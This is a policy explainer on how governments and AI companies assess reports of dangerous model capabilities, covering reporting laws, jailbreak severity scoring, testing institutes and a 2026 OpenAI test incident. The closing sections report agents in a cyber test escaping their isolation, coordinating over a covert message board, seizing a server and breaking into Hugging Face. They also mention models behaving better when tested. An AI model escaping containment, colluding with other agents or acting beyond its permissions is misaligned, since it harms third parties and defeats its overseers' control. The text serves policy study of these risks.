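Large developers have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and send California summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies have no duty to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger. It adds that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, although they are among the people most likely to find such a danger. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the state's emergency office may choose to review their reports.

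The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires faster reporting but defines an incident in the same way. A developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that a separate state standard conflicts with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

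In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists these as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to start the two-day period. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not.

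These duties also concern harm that has probably already happened, but the European Commission doesn't have to wait for a company to report. It gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and can fine a company 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model, including through access to source code, and finally require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

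A panel of 60 independent experts can send the office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel for an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Once the office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

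The alert procedure is slow for a rapid assessment. If the panel had sent a complete alert about Fable 5 on 11 June, the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, the office could have waited until 25 June just to decide whether to begin an evaluation. The office can move sooner, and it can open an evaluation without an alert when it can't get the answers it needs from the company's documents. But the alert procedure doesn't require a result within days.

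US federal officials have almost the opposite problem. They need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, but they could restrict Fable 5 without showing that they had tested it.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Someone also has to decide which reports to assess first. Anthropic's draft severity framework scores each cyber jailbreak on four axes and converts the total into a severity level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

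*Capability gain* is how much the jailbreak adds to the tools and information that attackers already have. A top score requires output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower. If a model lists 50 possible flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out the three. A jailbreak that scores zero on this axis gets level 0 without further scoring.

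*Breadth* is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.

*Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort it takes to go from knowing the technique to running an attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking. A jailbreak that produces expert-level exploits could therefore still score low on ease of weaponisation if an experienced prompter needs several hours to get each one.

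*Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret, can score zero.

Reviewers can raise the level set by the total, for instance if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, but they can't lower it.

In one invented report, a hobbyist posts a one-line prompt on a public forum. The prompt gets a model to look for security flaws in the code of any small website, and thousands of people copy it. Free scanners already find the same flaws. In a second invented report, a university team spends four months on a sequence of prompts that makes the model find and exploit flaws in several widely used email servers. No other tool or model the team tries can do this. The sequence is hard to use, and the team tells only the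 developer.

The hobbyist's prompt scores highly for breadth, ease and discoverability, but its capability gain is zero, so it gets level 0. The university's technique ranks higher, with scores that are top for capability gain, middling for breadth, low for ease and zero for discoverability. A newspaper might well rank them the other way round. The university's score depends on the team keeping the technique secret, so someone would need to rescore it as soon as a prompt leaked.

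The ranking could reverse because the framework adds the scores together. If the hobbyist's prompt found a few flaws that the scanners missed, its capability gain would be slight, but the scoring would continue, and high scores on the other three axes could lift it above the university's technique. Reviewers who noticed the problem could correct it by raising the university's level, since Anthropic lists the discovery of a critical new flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

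### Who should do the scoring?

CNAS wants the government to judge how severe reported jailbreaks are. It proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports, testing them and deciding when it is safe to make them public. The two agencies would also meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

CNAS assesses jailbreaks on its own four axes. Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth, and diffusion resembles discoverability but also covers how many people could reproduce the technique. "Unlocks" means how dangerous the released material is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's framework, means whether the jailbreak works for a single reply, a whole conversation or long tasks that the model carries out by itself. Depth would have been useful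 to assess for Fable 5, since Amazon's researchers had to do some of the work by hand.

One objection to Anthropic's rubric is that the companies drafting it sell AI models or access to them, so a low score saves them money. Another is that it measures capability gain against other available models. Anthropic aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and does not treat flaws that they can find as highly concerning. The same jailbreak is therefore rated less serious each time a competitor releases a stronger model, and if the industry released dangerous capabilities quickly enough, its scores could fall to zero. California's law is stricter because it exempts information only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

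Anthropic has a sound reason for its comparison, since attackers can switch to another model, as the security researchers' open letter argued. Developers also know a great deal about jailbreaks, and Anthropic has published the rubric as an early draft and asked for criticism. O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted a common language for such reports, suggested that NIST lead the work, but even they named the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as one alternative.

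The bigger risk is that companies apply a rubric they wrote to their own products. Ee and colleagues argued that outside evaluators should have the authority to choose their methods and scope. If CAISI scored the reports, it could still use a rubric that developers had helped write, as long as it also chose which models and tools to compare.

### A worked example

A severity score describes a confirmed jailbreak, but officials often have to act before anyone has confirmed one. The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to show what their decision depends on.

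An official receives a report that a model can carry out serious attacks on hospital networks. One in ten such reports is right, so the official starts by assuming a 10% chance that the capability is real. A one-day test detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

Out of 1,000 such reports, 100 would be real. The test would flag 80 of these, along with 90 of the 900 false reports. Only 80 of the 170 flagged reports, or about 47%, would be real, so a flagged report would still be slightly more likely to be false. Of the 830 reports not flagged, 20 would be real, or about 2.4%.

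Suppose that a day of unrestricted access to a model with a dangerous capability does 20 times as much harm as a day of restriction. If *p* is the chance that the capability is real, and a day of restriction does 1 unit of harm, then a day of unrestricted access does 20*p* units on average. Restriction does less harm on average when 20*p* is greater than 1, or *p* is above 5%.

The official should restrict the model immediately because 10% is already above the threshold, then keep the restriction if the test is positive and lift it if the test is negative. The test is worth running mainly because a negative result would let customers use the model again. The official's best option without a test has a daily loss of 1, compared with an average of 0.57 after a test.

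The cost ratio of 20 is the hardest number to defend, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Cost of a day's access to a dangerous model, compared with a day of restriction | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.1 times | Leave the model open, even after a positive test |
| 2.1 to 10 times | Leave it open during the test and restrict it after a positive result |
| 10 to 41.5 times | Restrict it immediately and lift the restriction after a negative result |
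| More than 41.5 times | Restrict it immediately and continue even after a negative result |

Two officials who agree about the technical evidence could therefore still disagree about whether to restrict the model. In June, Anthropic stressed the hundreds of millions of users who would lose Fable 5, while officials stressed foreign military intelligence. Some of their argument about the evidence may really have been about this ratio.

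The quality of the test matters most when the result is negative. If hurried testers detect only half of real cases, the chance that the model has the capability is still 5.8% after a negative result, and the restriction stays. Testers who have made only a few attempts may not know what share of real cases they would miss.

The decision also depends on the starting chance that the report is right. If one report in five is right, a single negative result lowers the chance to 5.3%, still just above the threshold. If only one in a hundred is right, the official should wait for the test, but a positive result would raise the chance to about 7.5% and justify a restriction. This is a reason to ask for the exact prompts and outputs first, since a report that includes them deserves a higher starting chance than a rumour.

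The calculation also assumes that a restriction prevents all the harm. If attackers could do half as much damage with another model, the threshold would double to 10%, and the official would have no clear reason to act before the test. If they could do just as much damage with another model, a restriction would prevent no harm, which was roughly Anthropic's argument about Fable 5. Restricting an open-weight model would also prevent no harm if the attackers had already downloaded it.

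Finally, the example assumes that the official lifts the restriction as soon as it does more harm than good. After a negative result, the benefits of each extra day offset only about half of its harm. A delay of a day or two is tolerable, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

### Choosing an interim measure

So far a restriction has meant switching the model off, but officials and companies have milder options. O'Brien and colleagues list limits on who can use a model, how often, for what purposes and with which capabilities. Blocking a single jailbreak disrupts customers least, but the company must know the technique and have time to build the block. Limiting access to trusted users works even when nobody knows exactly what the danger is, and defenders among those users can keep working.

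OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is the best recent example of limited access. The two White House offices responsible for cyber policy and for science and technology asked the company to release the model only to a small group the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The aim was to let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments got access, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Officials cited general security concerns and made no public claim about a particular capability.

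The GPT-5.6 preview began on 26 June 2026 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had already been showing the model to the government for a month. Approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so the restriction limited who could use the model more than what it could do. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that the White House cleared the model for general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

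This measure was much less disruptive than withdrawing Fable 5. The public had not yet started using GPT-5.6, so nobody's work stopped overnight, and the approved companies could use it throughout. In the worked example, a less disruptive restriction is worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion, so limited access is easier to justify than a shutdown when the evidence is vague. It is also tempting to ask for limited access every time because it causes so little disruption.

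OpenAI cooperated but objected. It told staff, according to The Information's sources there, that a staggered release was the best way to get the model to everyone soon. It also described the arrangement as voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, but Axios and TechSpot report that the government approved the partners. If officials could veto a customer two weeks after forcing a competitor's models offline, "voluntary" overstates how free OpenAI was to refuse.

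*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes a blog post in which OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the security researchers made the same point about defenders in the case of Fable 5, and most of them don't sell AI models. OpenAI also complained that it and the government were working before officials had finished the standards that the executive order called for. Without a published standard, neither OpenAI nor its customers could know in advance which test results would end or extend the preview.

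## How do governments organise the testing?

Every government that tests AI models must decide where the testers work, how they get access to a model and who receives their findings. Britain has a permanent technical institute. The United States has a small civilian hub that borrows specialists from other agencies and, since June 2026, a process led by its security agencies. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, but CAISI staff in the Commerce Department tested it.

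| | AISI | CAISI with the TRAINS Taskforce | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision, without powers in law | Commerce Secretary's directions and agreements with developers | Presidential order |
| Place in government | Science and technology ministry | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA lead; White House offices and NIST advise |
| Intelligence and weapons expertise | Works with defence scientists | Borrows experts from the NSA, the Pentagon, nuclear laboratories and others | NSA has the deciding role |
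| Can it compel access to a model? | No | No | No |
| Who receives the findings? | Ministers, allies, developers and sometimes the public | Federal agencies and developers; also the public until June 2026 | Federal agencies, and developers "as appropriate" |

### AISI

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. According to the institute, it is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. Because these staff are permanent, AISI can start investigating a report of a suspected capability without first borrowing a team from other departments. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use AISI's testing software, Inspect. This saves time in urgent cases because a second team can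 rerun a worrying test without rebuilding it.

In its advisory role, AISI informs British policymakers, shares findings with allies and works with developers. It also publishes some results, such as a comparison in which leading open-weight models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An official considering restricting a model can use that figure to estimate how soon attackers will be able to download an equally capable one.

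AISI turns to other parts of government for weapons expertise. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

AISI can't make a company hand over a model, so it relies on the goodwill of developers, most of them American. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that only legislation could change this. In September 2026 the White House asked the developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but the episode showed that a foreign government can interrupt its work.

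### CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI also dates from November 2023, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency, and gets access to models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026. NIST says CAISI's agreements cover assessment before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing.

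The TRAINS Taskforce supplies knowledge that a small unit can't keep in house. Its founding members in November 2024 were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. NIST gave the taskforce a wide remit that includes nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks and cyberattacks. Members lend specialists and equipment, and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming together.

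Suppose a customer reports that a model has explained how to make a nerve agent. CAISI's engineers can reproduce the answer and test how reliably the model gives it. They probably can't tell whether the recipe would work, but a chemist at a national laboratory might, perhaps after checking it against classified research. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, argues that only government expertise and classified data allow a thorough assessment of risks like this. Since early 2024, Anthropic has worked on nuclear risks with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile.

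The drawback of borrowing specialists is that they already have jobs. NIST's announcement describes joint research and exercises, but not a duty roster or a deadline for member agencies to send staff. In an emergency, CAISI may have to ask each agency to release people.

CAISI sends its findings to other agencies and to developers. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in September 2025 that working with CAISI and AISI had helped them find weaknesses in their defences against jailbreaks. Until officials told it to stop in June 2026, CAISI also published some of its assessments, including a comparison of leading US models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

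### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had shown how well a model could find and exploit software flaws. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a process for testing models before release.

The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are responsible for designing it and must consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through the head of NIST). Section 3 doesn't mention CAISI.

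The same agencies use the benchmark to set a threshold, and any model above it counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording doesn't make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Either way, the NSA is powerful, because the threshold largely determines which models are covered.

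A developer can then ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order calls for confidentiality, security and intellectual property protections during this time. The developer can also work with officials to choose the partners, who get the model early to strengthen their defences. The order has no criteria for choosing partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out.

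The 30 days end when the developer first releases the model to partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to 20 companies on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government's access would start on 2 August at the earliest.

Earlier drafts allowed 90 days. Mondaq describes the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. David Sacks was delighted with it. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), he wrote that companies could now take part without delaying their releases, and that the framework was meant only for models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for every new version.

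Under Section 3, the order cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit, so a developer that declines to take part does not break it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. That description is partly justified, because officials could still restrict Fable 5 under export rules.

### Who covers biological and chemical risks?

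The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus would not be a covered frontier model, so the order's 30 days of access would not apply to it.

CAISI remains responsible for biological and chemical risks. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned it to evaluate models for these risks together with the relevant agencies, which it can reach through TRAINS. The NSA's director decides how much capability is too much for cyberattacks, but the order gives nobody that job for biological and chemical risks. CAISI's testers could establish that a model gave serious help with a pathogen and still not know who was supposed to act on the finding.

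A bill in Congress would treat all these risks in the same way. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The NSA would check whether the models have serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30.

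The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of testers would lead to approval by default. This could easily happen with biology, because the NSA specialises in intercepting communications and protecting networks and would probably have to borrow biologists, as CAISI does now.

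### Does the order duplicate CAISI?

Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some administration officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. They had reason to think so, because CAISI was already testing models before release, its agreements allowed classified work, and the NSA was a founding member of TRAINS.

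OpenAI also wanted CAISI to keep its role. In the week of the order, it called for CAISI to run compulsory pre-release tests of the most powerful models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons, because large companies can afford mandatory reviews more easily than small ones.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted security to count for more in the evaluations. The best argument for their position is that testers need some of what the NSA knows about foreign hackers and vulnerable networks to judge whether a model's attack would matter, and the NSA can't share that knowledge widely. The order also filled a gap, since CAISI could measure a model's hacking skill but had no official threshold above which a model required special handling.

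However, the NSA could have drawn that line while CAISI ran the tests. The case for letting security agencies decide is stronger than the case for having them build a second testing process. Sacks separately worried that an overzealous process would slow down releases no matter who ran it.

The Fable 5 review gives some idea of how the two organisations divide the work in practice. CAISI seems to have run the tests, while the NSA checked the results and had a say in the decision. But this was a single case, and officials handled it before they had finished the framework.

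The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency would like to see more models than the order provides for (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The request has a practical reason, since nobody can be sure that a model falls below the cyber threshold until someone has tested it. But it fits badly with Sacks's account of a process for occasional leaps in capability, and any company can refuse it.

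### The position in December 2026

By December the White House and the security agencies had gained influence over testing, while CAISI had lost some of its independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report from October that three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the unit about six months earlier, so the White House was not simply taking staff from his department.

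In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said that CAISI staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will now affect CAISI's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Cairncross, who carried out the June order, has since lost his job and will not be there to run the process it created.

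In October Trump announced a new body above all of these, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump gave them the task of keeping the United States ahead in AI but did not announce any role for them in urgent testing.

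After American AI companies disclosed discoveries that weakened some of the cryptography now in use, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA assessed the problem with the companies. They concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to a joint statement of 2 December reported in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They did not name the affected systems. The NSA was an obvious choice for this work because it specialises in cryptography, but it would be a much less obvious choice if the suspected danger involved a virus.

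Companies are taking on more of the checking themselves. Under an accord with Trump signed in September, six of them are to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent board to oversee those teams is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Congress could still make government testing compulsory. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what form their work on AI will take.

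### The European Union and Japan

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs from AISI and CAISI mainly in its legal powers over developers. Its findings can therefore lead directly to enforcement by the Commission.

Egan and colleagues doubt that Europe has the skills to use such powers well. They argue that it is poorly placed to understand and test new risks because it has too few competitive AI companies and loses too many researchers to the United States. But their evidence is mostly about European industry, and the AI Office already employed more than 100 experts when they wrote. The office's powers are so new that there has been little time to find out whether Egan and colleagues are right.

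In February 2024, Japan's government placed an AI safety institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute's early work included guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems, which companies could apply to their own products. Such guides spread testing skills through industry, but they don't give a government a team it can send to investigate a report of a suspected dangerous capability.

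### How would each design cope in an emergency?

Egan and colleagues, writing only about the United States and seven months before the June order, said that a government needs to know what models can do and be able to change policy quickly and contain an incident. These three needs are also a useful test of the other designs.

Governments need access to models to learn what they can do, and in Britain and the United States companies can end that access whenever they like. Egan and colleagues cite one developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government on chemical, biological and nuclear assessments because of the legal risk. Disclosure can also hurt a company's reputation. Anthropic drew criticism after disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders, although other companies' models behaved similarly in later tests.

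They therefore want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary access fails. One possible basis is the Defense Production Act, which let a president demand information from industry for national defence until the relevant powers lapsed in September 2025. Congress had not renewed them when the report went to press. The plan would be most useful if a company's lawyers told it to stop talking, which neither CAISI's agreements nor the June order provides for.

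Egan and colleagues feared that the government would change policy too slowly, since a new federal regulation typically takes two or three years. They reviewed several faster powers, but each applies only narrowly. For instance, CISA can order federal civilian agencies, but not banks, to act within days. In 2024 it gave agencies two days to disconnect a vulnerable product from their networks. The president can restrict international transactions under emergency economic powers, but only if the emergency comes wholly or substantially from abroad.

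With Fable 5, Lutnick acted quickly by using an export control letter, which is not among the emergency powers that Egan and colleagues list. But the government had not agreed in advance what evidence would justify a restriction or what would end it. Egan and colleagues had proposed playbooks that set out which powers officials can use against each kind of risk and whom they need to tell. A playbook that also covered evidence and the conditions for lifting a restriction might have shortened the 18 days that followed the letter.

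One proposal for containing an AI incident is to copy the Cyber Response Group, in which senior officials from the security agencies meet regularly, not just in a crisis. When a serious cyberattack occurs, the group can set up a smaller team to run the response, as it did after hackers got into federal networks through SolarWinds software in 2020. The White House science office and the National Security Council would jointly lead the AI group, and CAISI would provide technical advice. The proposal also includes regular exercises with companies.

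The June order provides little of this. Its testing process is for models that are not yet on the market, so a report like Amazon's, about a model already on sale, would fall outside it unless the unpublished framework goes further. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and repair flaws in software. The clearinghouse could help a hospital patch a flaw that a model had discovered, but it has no part in deciding whether the model is dangerous.

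CAISI is better suited to handling a report about a released model, because its agreements cover assessment after release and its partners cover every main field of harm. It would need specialists on call and the authority to summon them. Egan and colleagues recommended making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks, but since June the administration has moved in the opposite direction.

AISI could probably start testing soonest, since its team is already in place. But if it found that an American model gave real help with a pathogen, it could only warn British ministers, the developer and the US government. The developer or the US government would still decide whether to restrict the model worldwide.

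## How do AI companies and outside evaluators organise it?

A developer can act on a worrying test result without anyone's permission. It has the model, the test records and the engineers who know both, and it can stop a test within minutes. It also has a lot to lose if the result is serious. OpenAI and Anthropic had to investigate their own models in the summer of 2026, and their reports describe the work in unusual detail.

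### From test result to decision

Suppose an unreleased model scores far higher than its predecessor on an automated biology test. The testing team first checks whether the score is real, since the model may have found the answers online. A virologist reads the model's answers and judges whether they would help anyone do harm. Security staff decide who can keep using the model in the meantime. A separate group weighs the risk against the safeguards, and an executive decides whether to release the model, add protections or hold it back.

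OpenAI says that safety leaders from several departments form its Safety Advisory Group, which assesses models and their safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security, and OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release. At Anthropic, co-founder Sam McCandlish is the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the company's safety framework, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

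Under the companies' 2025 frameworks, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate made the final decision on a release, while Anthropic's chief executive shared such decisions with the responsible scaling officer. Google DeepMind's framework had internal councils approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. None of the three frameworks gave an outside evaluator the right to stop a release.

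Employees can sometimes delay a model's release by objecting. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The model was much better at completing tasks, but the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI has also set a 30-minute deadline for staff to assess the most serious alerts from its automated monitors. The monitors read its models' written reasoning during training and testing, and page staff about these alerts at any hour. If the staff can't establish in that time that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A short pause in an internal test disrupts so little work that even a weak suspicion justifies it. OpenAI introduced the rule after an incident in which its staff let a suspicious test continue.

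### What outside evaluators do, and on what terms

Some outside evaluators supply the tests. The security company Irregular builds simulated networks in which Anthropic measures its models' hacking skills, and it helps run the exercises. SecureBio contributes knowledge of biological risks, and Apollo Research looks for signs that a model would deceive its developer. METR tests how much models can do on their own and reviews developers' arguments that their models are safe.

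METR relies on donations and takes no fees from AI companies, NDTV reports, but it accepts free access to their models. During six days of work at OpenAI in 2026, for example, METR's team used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

The developer usually decides how much confidential material an evaluator can publish, but METR has still criticised developers whose work it reviews. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged the company's redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report and disagreed with Anthropic about how well the company's tests would detect bad behaviour, since a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models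 automating research.

A review published in November shows the limits of this arrangement. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that its public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. But outsiders have little of the evidence for these findings, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers to speed up.

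### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It had turned off the usual safeguards, as capability tests require. It ran many copies of each model as agents, which work through a task by themselves, and meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

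The agents got around both restrictions through an internal server that supplied them with software. They used it as a message board and as a way onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July using login credentials that other people had left exposed online. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

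OpenAI staff had noticed parts of this behaviour well before the attack:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board and had reached the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
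| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity involving the server's credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

Staff had therefore seen the message board twice before 5 July, but those leading the response that day treated it as a security fault in one server. Their repairs wiped the board, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and they built a new board the same day. A short note from the team that noticed the problem in May might have kept the tests switched off.

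OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report OpenAI published the same day says only that they "could have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the milder wording.

OpenAI was also slow to recognise its own part in the attack. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the breach. By then Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said truthfully that its security team had discovered the activity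 internally, but did not mention how late the discovery came.

The full investigation took 38 days, from the alert on 19 July to the report on 26 August. Staff from across OpenAI carried it out and reported to the company's executives. Outside lawyers helped, as did CrowdStrike, a security company that checked the main findings. The staff reconstructed the agents' actions and used AI to search millions of records from earlier training and testing for similar behaviour. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but it found another version still running on 29 July.

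OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they might do less well against behaviour nobody has seen before.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They and the company agreed on seven questions, including what the agents had done, why, and whether they had tried to hide it. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI had handled the incident. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the early warnings went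 unheeded.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The team started with about 80 transcripts, which are records of an agent's reasoning and actions, and received about 200 more during the visit. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, the team traced a sample of messages back to their authors and realised that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the team had seen roughly 30% of it. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, and the team estimated that its final collection of about 1,300 transcripts covered just over 90% of the activity on the board.

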